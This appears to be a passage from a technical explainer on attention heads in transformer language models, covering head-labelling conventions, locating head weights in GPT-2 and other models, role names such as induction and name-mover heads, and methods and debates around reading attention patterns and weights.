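Sometimes readers have to infer whether a paper numbers layers from zero or one. Elhage and colleagues label an induction head 1:8 in a two-layer model whose induction heads are all in the second layer, so the layer number must count from zero. But their numbering is inconsistent, because the paper refers to a "layer 0 head" in one place and to "layer 1 and layer 2" of the same model in another.

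If a head's label contains a 0, the numbering starts at zero. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a label that contains a 12 means the numbering starts at one. Clark and colleagues studied such a model, the base version of BERT, but the ten labels in their tables contain neither number, so the starting number is unclear. They report that head 8-10 links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word two places to the left. Running the same test on L8H10 and L7H9, counting from zero, should show which head they meant.

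### Choosing the wrong head

An indexing error is hard to notice because it usually leads to another real head. The table shows which heads someone looking for L10H7 in GPT-2 small might end up at, with the roles that Yamagiwa and colleagues list for each.

| Mistake | Head chosen | Listed role |
|---|---|---|
| None | L10H7 | negative name mover |
| Reading both numbers as counted from one | L9H6 | name mover |
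| Reading only the layer as counted from one | L9H7 | backup name mover |
| Reading only the head as counted from one | L10H6 | backup name mover |
| Swapping the two numbers | L7H10 | induction head |

Heads in these roles affect the output when GPT-2 small completes a sentence that first mentions John and Mary and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary". Name movers raise the score of the correct name, and negative name movers lower it. A reader who makes the first mistake would therefore find a head that responds to names as expected but has the opposite effect on the output.

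When a head's name is written with a full stop, a spreadsheet may treat 10.10 as a decimal number and shorten it to 10.1, which turns L10H10 into L10H1. Yamagiwa and colleagues list both heads as backup name movers, so the mistake might not be obvious from the results.

### Finding L10H7 in the weights

Some programs put all the heads of a model in a single list. A head's flat index is its position in that list, counted from zero. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so the flat index of L10H7 is 10 × 12 + 7 = 127. Dividing 127 by 12 gives 10 with a remainder of 7, which recovers the label. The conversion depends on the number of heads per layer. In GPT-2 medium, which has 16, flat index 127 is L7H15.

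Hugging Face's Transformers library, a common way to load GPT-2, stores a whole layer's query, key and value matrices side by side in one matrix with 768 rows and 2,304 columns. The first 768 columns produce queries, the next 768 keys and the last 768 values. Within each part, the heads are in order with 64 columns each, so head 7 starts after 7 × 64 = 448 columns. The output matrix is separate, and each head has 64 rows in it.

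| Matrix of L10H7 | Calculation of the start | Location, counted from zero |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | 7 × 64 | columns 448–511 of the fused matrix |
| W_K | 768 + 7 × 64 | columns 1216–1279 of the fused matrix |
| W_V | 1,536 + 7 × 64 | columns 1984–2047 of the fused matrix |
| W_O | 7 × 64 | rows 448–511 of the output matrix |

In code, the second number of each range is one higher, because Python leaves out the end of a range:

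```
attn = model.transformer.h[10].attn
W_Q  = attn.c_attn.weight[:, 448:512]      # 768 × 64
W_K  = attn.c_attn.weight[:, 1216:1280]    # 768 × 64
W_V  = attn.c_attn.weight[:, 1984:2048]    # 768 × 64
W_O  = attn.c_proj.weight[448:512, :]      # 64 × 768
```

GPT-2 also adds biases to queries, keys and values. The fused bias vector has 2,304 entries in the same order, so the same ranges select the biases of L10H7.

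A wrong slice often has the right shape, so it causes no error. A good check is to compute the head's attention pattern from the sliced weights for a short text and compare it with the pattern the library returns. The calculation must include the biases and start from the residual vectors after layer normalisation. If the model returns its patterns as `attentions`, the pattern of L10H7 for the first text in a batch is `attentions[10][0, 7]`.

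The library returns a list of residual vectors, which is numbered differently. It has 13 entries for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small because the first entry is the embedding. Entry 10 is therefore the input to layer 10, and entry 11 is that layer's output.

### The same head in TransformerLens

TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, stores attention weights with a separate index for heads. In its `HookedTransformer` class, `model.W_Q` has the shape 12 × 12 × 768 × 64 (layers, heads, d_model, d_head). The query matrix of L10H7 is `model.W_Q[10, 7]`, and `W_K` and `W_V` work the same way. The output matrix, `model.W_O[10, 7]`, is 64 × 768.

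These matrices may differ from the original weights. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* loads GPT-2 small with four settings that simplify the model's internals without changing its output. One merges the learned scaling of layer normalisation into the matrices that read from the residual stream. Another replaces each head's matrices with different ones that have the same QK and OV products, which is possible because the architecture does not fix a coordinate system inside a head.

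Such changes can affect an analysis based on weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by a standard score for how strongly an earlier head's output feeds into a later one, and took the top 20 pairs each for queries, keys and values. With the original weights, 20 of these 60 connections involved at least one head with a known role. After they applied TransformerLens-style preprocessing, only nine did. With their own measure, which depends on the directions a head reads and writes but not on the size of its weights, the count went from 42 to 41. Anyone reporting numbers from a head's weights should therefore state the settings used to load the model.

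During a run, TransformerLens can store the intermediate values of each layer under fixed names. For layer 10 of GPT-2 small, the main ones are:

| Value | Name | Array shape | Selecting head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | `blocks.10.attn.hook_q` | text × position × 12 × 64 | `[:, :, 7, :]` |
| Keys | `blocks.10.attn.hook_k` | text × position × 12 × 64 | `[:, :, 7, :]` |
| Values | `blocks.10.attn.hook_v` | text × position × 12 × 64 | `[:, :, 7, :]` |
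| Scores before the softmax | `blocks.10.attn.hook_attn_scores` | text × 12 × attending position × attended position | `[:, 7, :, :]` |
| Attention pattern | `blocks.10.attn.hook_pattern` | text × 12 × attending position × attended position | `[:, 7, :, :]` |
| Weighted sum of values | `blocks.10.attn.hook_z` | text × position × 12 × 64 | `[:, :, 7, :]` |
| Output to the residual stream | `blocks.10.attn.hook_result` | text × position × 12 × 768 | `[:, :, 7, :]` |
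| Output of the whole layer | `blocks.10.hook_attn_out` | text × position × 768 | not possible |

The head is the second dimension of the array for attention patterns but the third for queries, keys and values. Someone who tries to select head 7 from an array of queries using the index for patterns will get position 7 in every head. This produces no error if the text has at least eight tokens.

TransformerLens doesn't compute `hook_result` unless the user sets `use_attn_result` to true, because separate outputs for 12 heads take 12 times as much memory as their sum. When it's off, users can still compute a head's output by multiplying the head's part of `hook_z` by its output matrix.

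Positions can also be off by one. The demo adds a special token to the start of each text, so the first word is at position 1 rather than 0. OpenAI didn't train GPT-2 with this token, but according to the demo, it often makes the model's behaviour more stable. Someone who runs the same text without it has to subtract one from every position, and may also see different attention patterns.

### Other ways of storing heads

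The ranges for L10H7 don't apply to every model with heads of the same size, partly because some implementations store the transpose of each matrix. GPT-2's matrices in Hugging Face have one row per input and one column per output. PyTorch's standard linear layer, which most newer models use, has one row per output and one column per input, so a head's query, key and value weights are in rows and its output weights are in columns.

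Papers differ in the same way. Yamagiwa and colleagues write the query matrix of a head in GPT-2 small as 64 × 768, and point out that the order of multiplication depends on whether token vectors are rows or columns.

In GPT-2 small, head 7's output weights are rows 448–511 of its layer's output matrix. The matrix is square, so taking columns 448–511 by mistake raises no error. Those columns contain the weights that all 12 heads use to write to 64 of the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, and those coordinates have no particular connection to head 7.

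Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI released for research, uses a different order. Its fused matrix contains the query, key and value weights of head 0, then those of head 1, and so on. Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, and the same widths. Each head has 3 × 64 = 192 rows, so head 7 starts at row 1344. Its query weights are in rows 1344–1407, its key weights in rows 1408–1471 and its value weights in rows 1472–1535.

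Using GPT-2's ranges on this model would give three matrices of the right size, but all three would be key matrices. Rows 448–511 belong to the keys of head 2, rows 1216–1279 to the keys of head 6 and rows 1984–2047 to the keys of head 10.

Encoder-decoder models need a longer label. In the translation model that Michel and colleagues pruned, each encoder layer has one set of attention heads, but each decoder layer has two, one that attends to the translation so far and one that attends to the source sentence. L3H5 could therefore refer to any of three heads, so the label also has to specify encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention or encoder-decoder attention.

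### Numbering with shared keys and values

In models with grouped-query attention, the head number normally refers to the query head. The shared key and value heads are fewer and have their own numbering.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 query heads and eight key-value heads in each layer, so four query heads share each key-value head. Query heads 0 to 3 use key-value head 0, query heads 4 to 7 use key-value head 1, and so on. Dividing a query head's number by four and rounding down gives the number of its key-value head. Query head 19 therefore shares key-value head 4 with query heads 16, 17 and 18.

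The heads in this model are 128 dimensions wide. In Hugging Face's version, the query weights of head 19 are in rows 2432–2559 of the query matrix, and its output weights are in columns 2432–2559 of the output matrix. Its key and value weights are in rows 512–639 of the key and value matrices, which have only 1,024 rows each.

Code that gives each query head its own keys and values has to copy the shared ones in the right order. Repeating key-value head 0 four times, then head 1 four times, and so on, gives the correct pairing. Repeating the whole sequence from 0 to 7 four times gives an array of the same size but pairs query head 19 with key-value head 3 instead of head 4.

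Copying also creates heads that are partly identical. Yamagiwa and colleagues tried copying with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with grouped-query attention, when searching for heads with unusually strong connections to others. They left the model out of that analysis because many heads received exactly the same score as others. An experiment that changes a shared key or value has a similar problem. In the Llama example, changing the keys of key-value head 4 affects all four query heads in its group, so the result can't be attributed to head 19 alone.

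### What a label does not identify

A head's layer number gives its place in the order of computation. L10H7 can use the outputs of the 120 heads in layers 0 to 9, and the only heads that can use its output are the 12 in layer 11. The head number is arbitrary, because the order of the heads in a layer doesn't affect the sum of their outputs.

One could swap heads 0 and 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small by exchanging columns 0–63 with columns 448–511 in the query, key and value parts of the fused matrix, then doing the same with the matching biases and the corresponding rows of the output matrix. The model would compute the same function, apart from tiny rounding differences, but L10H7 would become L10H0. The 12 heads in each layer can be ordered in 12! = 479,001,600 ways, so there are about 10^104 ways to number the heads across all 12 layers.

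Grouped-query attention allows fewer orderings of heads, because query heads have to stay with the keys they use. One can reorder whole groups and the query heads within each group. For 32 query heads in eight groups, this leaves 8! × (4!)^8 orders, or about 4 × 10^15, compared with about 3 × 10^35 if every head had its own keys and values.

There is therefore no reason to expect heads with the same number to have the same function in different models. Developers normally draw the initial weights of every head in a layer from the same random distribution, so head 7 is no more likely than the others in its layer to take on a particular function. If OpenAI trained GPT-2 small again from different initial weights, a head similar to L10H7 might appear under another number, in another layer or not at all.

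BERT-base and GPT-2 small both have 12 layers of 12 heads, so unrelated heads in the two models can have the same label, which can be misleading. In BERT, the head that Clark and colleagues call 8-10 attends from direct objects to verbs. In GPT-2 small, the head that Yamagiwa and colleagues call L8H10 is an S-inhibition head, which affects how later heads attend to names. The labels match by coincidence, even if both are numbered from zero.

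Labels are more useful for comparing a model with its fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning starts from the model's existing weights and normally keeps each head in its place, so L10H7 in the new model developed from L10H7 in the old one. Its behaviour may have changed, however, so researchers need to test it again.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Differences between heads can emerge during training, as they did in Michel and colleagues' translation model, so a label can also refer to an undifferentiated head at one checkpoint and a specialised one at another. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model, and L10H7 exists in all 154 for the 160-million-parameter version. A full reference to a head names the model, its size, the checkpoint, the layer and the head.

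### Role names

Because head numbers don't transfer between models, researchers also name heads for what they appear to do. They can then compare the induction heads of two models even if none of the head numbers match. Yamagiwa and colleagues extended their analysis from GPT-2 small to two other models by using roles that another team had assigned to heads in those models.

The table gives common role names and what each is supposed to describe. Yamagiwa and colleagues list the example heads, all from GPT-2 small, but give none for the last two roles. The S in S-inhibition stands for the subject, such as "John" in the sentence about John and Mary.

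| Role name | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Attends to its own position | L0H3 |
| Previous-token | Attends to the token just before | L4H11 |
| Duplicate-token | Attends to an earlier copy of the current token | L3H0 |
| Induction | Attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token, and raises its score | L5H5 |
| S-inhibition | Makes later heads attend less to the repeated subject | L8H10 |
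| Name mover | Attends to a name and raises its score | L9H9 |
| Backup name mover | Takes over when researchers remove the name movers | L10H6 |
| Negative name mover | Attends to a name and lowers its score | L11H10 |
| Copy-suppression | Lowers the score of an earlier token that the model was about to repeat | L10H7 |
| Successor | Raises the score of the next item in a series, such as the next number or day of the week | – |
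| Retrieval | Attends to the required information in a long text | – |

Head names describe different kinds of things. "Previous-token" describes where a head attends, "copy-suppression" describes its effect on the output, and "name mover" comes from a particular task. The survey by Zheng and colleagues includes more than 30 names, some of which refer only to a statistical relationship. "Truthfulness heads", for example, are heads whose activity correlates strongly with whether the model's answers are true.

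Whether a head gets a role name also depends on the cutoff and exclusion rules researchers choose. Yamagiwa and colleagues scored the heads of GPT-2 small on 128 sequences, each made of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Five heads had induction scores of 0.85 to 0.94, and the next five scored 0.37 to 0.47. They called the top ten induction heads, except for those that already had another role. Their list therefore includes L5H0, which scored 0.425, but omits L10H1, L9H9 and L9H6, which scored higher but were already name movers or backup name movers. The scores of their previous-token heads vary even more, from 0.988 for L4H11 to 0.330 for L3H6.

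Wang and colleagues list four induction heads in GPT-2 small: L5H5, L5H8, L5H9 and L6H9. Only L5H5 and L6H9 are also among the six in Yamagiwa and colleagues' later list. The two studies also disagree about one duplicate-token head. Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced L0H10 with L0H5, which had the highest score in their test, and noted that it also scores much higher than L0H10 in Wang and colleagues' results. Differences like these are a reason to give a head's label along with its role name. Another researcher can test whether L5H0 is an induction head, but can't test a claim about "the induction heads of GPT-2 small" without knowing which heads it covers.

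A head's name can be open to question even when it is based on a precise definition. Yamagiwa and colleagues define the identity score as the average weight a head gives to its own position, and describe L4H7 as an identity head with an attention pattern close to a diagonal matrix. Its score is 0.358, so on average nearly two thirds of its attention goes to other positions. That score is far above the roughly 0.03 a head would get by attending equally to all available positions, but also far below L0H3's 0.966.

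The same word can refer to different roles. The survey by Zheng and colleagues also calls the inhibition head a "suppression head", which makes it easy to confuse with the copy-suppression head. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads such as L8H10 change the queries of later heads and therefore where those heads attend, while the copy-suppression head L10H7 directly lowers a token's score. The survey also lists two names for nearly the same role. Both "amplification heads" and "correct heads" strengthen the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, while "correct letter heads" do the earlier job of matching the answer to its letter.

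One head can also have several roles. Yamagiwa and colleagues allow only one role per head and list L10H7 as a negative name mover, but they note that it also has a high induction score and that later work describes it as a copy-suppression head. A list with one name per head can therefore make heads look more specialised than they are. Their list also covers only 36 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and the other 108 may still have functions.

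*Attention Head Labels*, a set of online notes, treats role names as hypotheses about what a head computes rather than as fixed types of head. It distinguishes names based on an attention pattern from names that describe a mechanism, which require evidence about what the head writes and what happens when researchers change it. For example, name movers and negative name movers can both attend strongly to the same name, so their attention patterns may look alike even though they have opposite effects on the name's score.

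## Reading attention patterns

The oldest method for studying attention heads is to read their attention patterns. Researchers run text through a model, record each head's pattern, and check whether the large attention weights follow a relation that a person can name. They use this method to assign role names such as "previous-token" and "duplicate-token". It takes little compute, because one run gives the patterns of every head without changing the model.

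### Matching heads to grammatical relations

Clark and colleagues applied the method to all 144 heads of BERT-base. They began with 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, each up to 128 tokens long. On average, four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next token, which is possible because BERT has no causal mask.

"What Does BERT Look At?" tests attention heads for grammar by treating each one as a classifier that needs no training. For any word, the head's prediction is the other word it attends to most. The paper compares these predictions with the grammatical annotations in a standard collection of Wall Street Journal sentences. BERT splits about 8% of the words into several tokens, so the paper adds up the attention that a word's tokens receive and averages the attention they give.

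A head's high accuracy on a grammatical relation can be misleading, because many relations usually link words a fixed distance apart. A determiner such as "the" often comes directly before its noun, so a head that always attends to the next word would often pick out the noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

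| Relation | Best head (%) | Fixed-distance rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb particle to verb ("up" to "gave") | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner to noun ("the" to "cat") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Passive auxiliary to verb ("was" to "sold") | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive to noun ("her" to "car") | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition to its object ("in" to "Paris") | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifier to noun ("stock" to "market") | 70.4 | 70.2 |
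| Subject to verb ("Ann" to "paid") | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The particle head has the highest accuracy, but the rule is nearly as accurate. The determiner and preposition heads are stronger evidence because they beat the rule by more than 40 points. The noun modifier head beats it by 0.2 points, which could easily come from picking the best of 144 heads.

No single head did well on grammar as a whole. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier that combined the attention weights of all heads with information about the words. It found the right word 77% of the time, more than twice as often as the best single head, so BERT's grammatical information is spread over many heads.

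One head also did fairly well at coreference, linking a phrase such as "she" to an earlier mention of the same person. It picked a correct earlier mention in 65% of cases, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a simple rule-based system.

These accuracies are measured only on the words that stand in the relation, so the accuracy of the direct-object head, for example, doesn't reflect what the head does at other words in a sentence.

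### Specialised heads and pruning

A head can follow a grammatical relation even if the model doesn't depend on that head. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) therefore both examined heads' attention patterns and removed heads. They studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French, and focused on the encoder, which has six layers of eight heads.

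"Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention" (Voita et al., 2019) defines three roles for attention heads. A positional head gives its largest weight to the same relative position, such as the previous token, at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head follows a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a fixed-distance rule. A rare-word head attends to rare words, and every model studied had one in its first layer. In the model trained on film and television subtitles, this head gave its largest weight to the rarest token in 66% of sentences, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common tokens.

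How well a head followed a relation depended on the training data. In the English-Russian model trained on subtitles, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time, compared with 45% for the rule. In the model trained on data from WMT, a translation competition, the figures were 45% and 35%. Voita and colleagues suggest that translating subtitles requires more attention to subjects because many more of the sentences have "I" or "you" as the subject, and Russian verbs change form with the person.

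To find out which heads the model needed, they multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and trained the gates to close where possible. The natural penalty would be the number of open gates, but a count has no useful gradient. They instead made each gate random during training, with some probability of being exactly 0, and penalised the probability that it was open:

```
loss = translation loss + λ × Σ P(gate of head i is not 0)
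```

A larger λ removes more heads. In practice, nearly every gate ended up either almost always open or almost always closed. Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model and kept the decoder fixed so that the encoder heads' functions couldn't move to the decoder.

Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from the model trained on WMT data lowered its score by 0.15 BLEU. The subtitle model lost 0.25 BLEU with only four encoder heads left. With 17 heads left, it still had heads in every role, and the specialised heads were the last to be removed. Reading attention patterns and pruning agree here, since the heads with recognisable patterns are also the ones that matter most to the model's performance.

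The agreement is weaker than it looks for two reasons. Voita and colleagues identified the roles by looking mainly at heads that a separate measure had ranked as important, so they were less likely to notice roles among unimportant heads. The encoder also kept training during pruning, and some functions moved between heads; for example, some positional heads began to follow grammatical relations as other heads were pruned. A surviving syntactic head may therefore not have been syntactic in the original model.

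In the same study, Voita and colleagues pruned all three kinds of attention in the WMT model, from 144 heads to 26, and then trained a new model from scratch with the same 26 heads to compare with the pruned one. Michel and colleagues did not make this comparison in their work on pruning. The full model scored 29.6 BLEU, the pruned one 28.90 and the new one 28.41. This supports the view that surplus heads help during training, although the gap is small and the pruned model had trained for longer.

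### Turning a pattern into a score

Large models can have more than a thousand heads, which makes it impractical to inspect their attention patterns by eye. Researchers instead choose a text in which they know where a head with a given role should attend, and average the attention weight each head puts there. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) applies this method to induction heads, using a measure called the prefix-matching score.

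The text is a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. Using random tokens rules out attention based on which word would plausibly come next. In ordinary text, a head might attend to a word for that reason, whether or not the word followed an earlier copy of the current one.

For example, the text "lamp seven blue of lamp seven blue of" has positions 0 to 7. At position 4, the second "lamp", an induction head should attend to position 1, which holds the "seven" that followed the first "lamp". The weights below are invented.

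| Position | Token | Position an induction head should attend to | Weight there | Weight on the earlier copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | lamp | 1 (seven) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 5 | seven | 2 (blue) | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 6 | blue | 3 (of) | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 7 | of | 4 (lamp) | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The prefix-matching score is the average of the fourth column, 0.75. The average of the last column, 0.08, measures how much the head behaves like a duplicate-token head, whose target is one position before the prefix-matching target. A head that attends equally to all available positions would get a prefix-matching score of 0.16 on this text. With 100 random tokens repeated once, it would get 0.007, so longer sequences make a high score more informative.

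If the rows of `pattern` are attending positions and `n` is the number of random tokens, the relevant weights lie on one diagonal:

```
score = pattern.diagonal(1 - n)[1:].mean()
```

The code skips the first entry because it belongs to the last token of the first copy, before the repetition begins. If the text begins with a special start token, the code must skip two entries. The first is the weight on the start token, which is often large and would inflate the score.

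A high prefix-matching score shows only where the head attends, so Olsson and colleagues use a separate copying score to measure whether it also raises the logit of the attended token. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that helps translate between English, French and German scored 0.85 for prefix matching but 0.20 for copying. Their models with more than 16 layers contain a few heads that match prefixes well but have negative copying scores, meaning they lower the logit of the attended token. The copy-suppression head L10H7 in GPT-2 small is similar.

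The score also misses some of what a head does with ordinary text. Another head in the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.94 on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues gave it lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, even though the words differed.

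Researchers can test a description of an attention pattern by replacing the real pattern with the described one. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported such a test in a comment published with the paper. Using two-layer models without MLP layers, he and his colleagues measured how much of the increase in loss from removing a head could be avoided by giving it an idealised pattern instead. For a previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For an induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches avoided about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%. The usual description of an induction head's pattern is therefore a good summary, but it leaves out about a quarter of the head's effect on the loss.

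The retrieval score applies the same idea to long texts. Researchers hide a fact in a long document, ask the model about it, and check each token of the answer. A head gets credit when the token it attends to most is part of the hidden fact and is also the token the model produces. If this happens for six of the fact's ten tokens, the head scores 0.6. A head can get this credit even when a different head supplies the answer. The number of heads above a threshold is also a weak indicator of how well a model retrieves. Among Tokui and colleagues' smaller models, those with the widest heads had the best long-text scores but no more retrieval heads than the others.

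### Induction heads during training

Researchers can use a score to follow a head's role through training. Olsson and colleagues computed prefix-matching scores for 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, at up to 200 points in training. They compared the scores with in-context learning, which they measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

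In-context learning improved abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The difference in loss between the two positions rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, at which point the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The difference then stayed nearly constant for the rest of training, in both small and large models. Induction heads appeared during the same period. One-layer models developed neither the abrupt improvement nor induction heads. This is expected if in-context learning depends on induction heads, because an induction head needs a head in an earlier layer.

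This evidence is correlational, and Olsson and colleagues point out an alternative explanation. A model may first learn to combine heads from different layers during this window, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time. They also had only about 15 measurements for each of the larger models, so two changes could easily seem to coincide.

To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

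```
new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1
```

Each head has its own s, a number between 0 and 1 learned in training. With mixed keys, a single layer is enough for an induction head. One-layer models showed the abrupt improvement they had previously lacked, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. This evidence comes from an experiment rather than an observation, but mixed keys could also help mechanisms other than induction heads.

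The strongest evidence comes from removing heads from trained models. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their large models, and they grade their evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
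| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The paper's best-known claim, that induction heads may explain most in-context learning in large models, is thus the one with the least direct support.

### What patterns hide

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. When no token is relevant, many heads put most of their attention on an attention sink, a token that has little effect on their output. In GPT-style models this is usually the first token, which is why Scherlis's simplified induction head had to attend there too.

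In BERT, the sink is a separator token that marks the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues found that separators received more than half of all attention in the layers they number 6 to 10. If attention were even, the two separators in a 128-token input would together get less than 2%. More than 90% of the attention from separators went to the separators themselves. This is evidence against the explanation that separators collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use, because in that case heads should attend broadly from them.

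Clark and colleagues also measured how much BERT's loss would respond to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, the loss hardly responded to changes in attention to the separator. They conclude that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply. In the direct-object head, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator, which fits this account. The measurement covers only small changes, so it doesn't show what would happen if the model had no separator.

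Sinks can make a specialised head look inactive, because a head that rarely applies will have most of its attention, averaged over a text, on the first token. Sinks can also distort scores. Olsson and colleagues accidentally left the start token out of their copying test, and note that this could give unusually low scores to some heads that match prefixes in real text.

Attention weights also don't measure the size of the vectors a head moves. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token and 0.1 on a name. If its OV circuit turns the first token's residual vector into a vector of length 0.2 and the name's into one of length 5, their contributions have lengths 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The name contributes more, although it receives only a ninth as much attention.

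Attention weights don't reflect the lengths of the value vectors they multiply. A value-weighted pattern corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, credits Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) with taking these lengths into account. Measuring the length after applying the output matrix is safer, because rescaling a head's value vectors doesn't change what the head does if the output matrix compensates. Even then, the length leaves out direction, so two large contributions may cancel or have little effect on later layers.

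Patterns also show which position a head attends to, but not what information it reads there, which earlier heads may have written. An induction head attends from the second "lamp" to "seven" because an earlier head has recorded at "seven" that the previous token was "lamp". Olsson and colleagues note that the identity of the attended token barely affects where the head attends, though it determines what the head copies. Someone who saw only the pattern might conclude that the head attends to "seven" because of the word itself.

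### Whether attention explains a prediction

Two papers from 2019 have conflicting conclusions about whether attention weights can explain a model's output. Both are about recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text one word at a time and updates an internal state. A single attention layer then averages the states to make a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention shows which words matter, it should rank words in much the same order as other measures of importance. They compared attention with two such measures, the effect of small changes to each word's input and the effect of deleting the word. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Attention's agreement with the first measure averaged only 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1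 for newsgroup posts.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, agreement rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspect the recurrent network lowers agreement by mixing information from other words into each state before the attention layer receives it. The same concern applies to transformers, where every attention layer after the first receives vectors that earlier heads have already mixed.

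In their second test, Jain and Wallace checked whether a different attention pattern would have changed the prediction. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste". They found alternative weights that put the attention on "was" instead and gave the same output, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They found such alternatives for many texts, but seldom when a few words decided the answer, as when a hospital record showed that a patient had diabetes.

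Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text and inserted them by hand, so no trained attention layer had produced them. Alternative weights are also easy to find when each film review has 179 weights on average and the model gives only a yes-or-no output. Finding a second explanation also doesn't show that the first is wrong.

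Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original while attending differently. They succeeded, though their patterns differed from the original less than Jain and Wallace's did. They then used the patterns as fixed weights in a simple model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this model had an F1 score (1 is perfect) of 0.905 with the original pattern, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with a pattern from a model trained to attend differently. This shows that the original pattern contained information about which words were useful. Results were similar on three of the four datasets, but on the fourth, about types of anaemia, the alternative pattern did as well as the original.

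*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides rely mainly on experiments. For a transformer head, counting equations answers part of the question. In GPT-2 small, a head computes a result vector of 64 numbers at each position. A different set of attention weights gives the same vector if it satisfies 64 equations, one for each number, plus another because the weights must sum to one. At any position that can attend to more than 65 tokens, there are more weights than equations, so infinitely many patterns give the same result. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because the head's query and key matrices may be unable to produce those patterns.

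The dispute affects claims about where a head attends less than claims about why a model gave an answer. The claim that a head attends from direct objects to their verbs describes what its QK circuit does, and it can be true even if other attention patterns would produce the same output. It is much less secure to claim that a model answered "Mary" because a head attended to "Mary", since that also depends on what the head wrote and whether later layers used it.

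Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that the dispute helped move researchers from visualising attention towards removing heads, and that patterns are best used to generate hypotheses for such experiments. Clark and colleagues' results, for example, are solid evidence about where certain heads in BERT attend, but they don't establish that BERT relies on those heads to process grammar, because the study removed none of them.

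## Reading a head's weights

An attention pattern shows what a head did on one text, so conclusions from patterns depend on which texts a researcher chose. A head's weights are the same for every text, but they are hard to read directly because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Researchers therefore translate the head's matrices into the model's vocabulary, which people can already read.

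### Token-to-token tables

The embedding matrix E has one row per token, which is the vector the model puts into the residual stream when it reads that token. The unembedding matrix U has one column per token and turns a residual vector into logits. Multiplying a head's QK and OV circuits by these matrices gives two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

```
QK table = E (W_Q W_Kᵀ) Eᵀ     row: attending token    column: attended token
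OV table = E (W_V W_O) U       row: attended token     column: possible next token
```

An entry in the QK table is the attention score from one token to another, before division by √d_head. An entry in the OV table is the amount the head adds to an output token's logit if it puts all its attention on the attended token.

For example, take head 0 of the toy layer and suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "cat", "sat" and "mat", with embeddings (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1). Suppose also that the unembedding uses the same vectors, as in GPT-2.

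| Token | Score for attending to cat, sat, mat | Effect on the logits of cat, sat, mat when attended to |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 2, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| sat | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 3 |
| mat | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 0, 2 |

At "mat", the head attends most to "mat" and least to "sat". Any attention it gives to "sat" mainly raises the logit of "mat".

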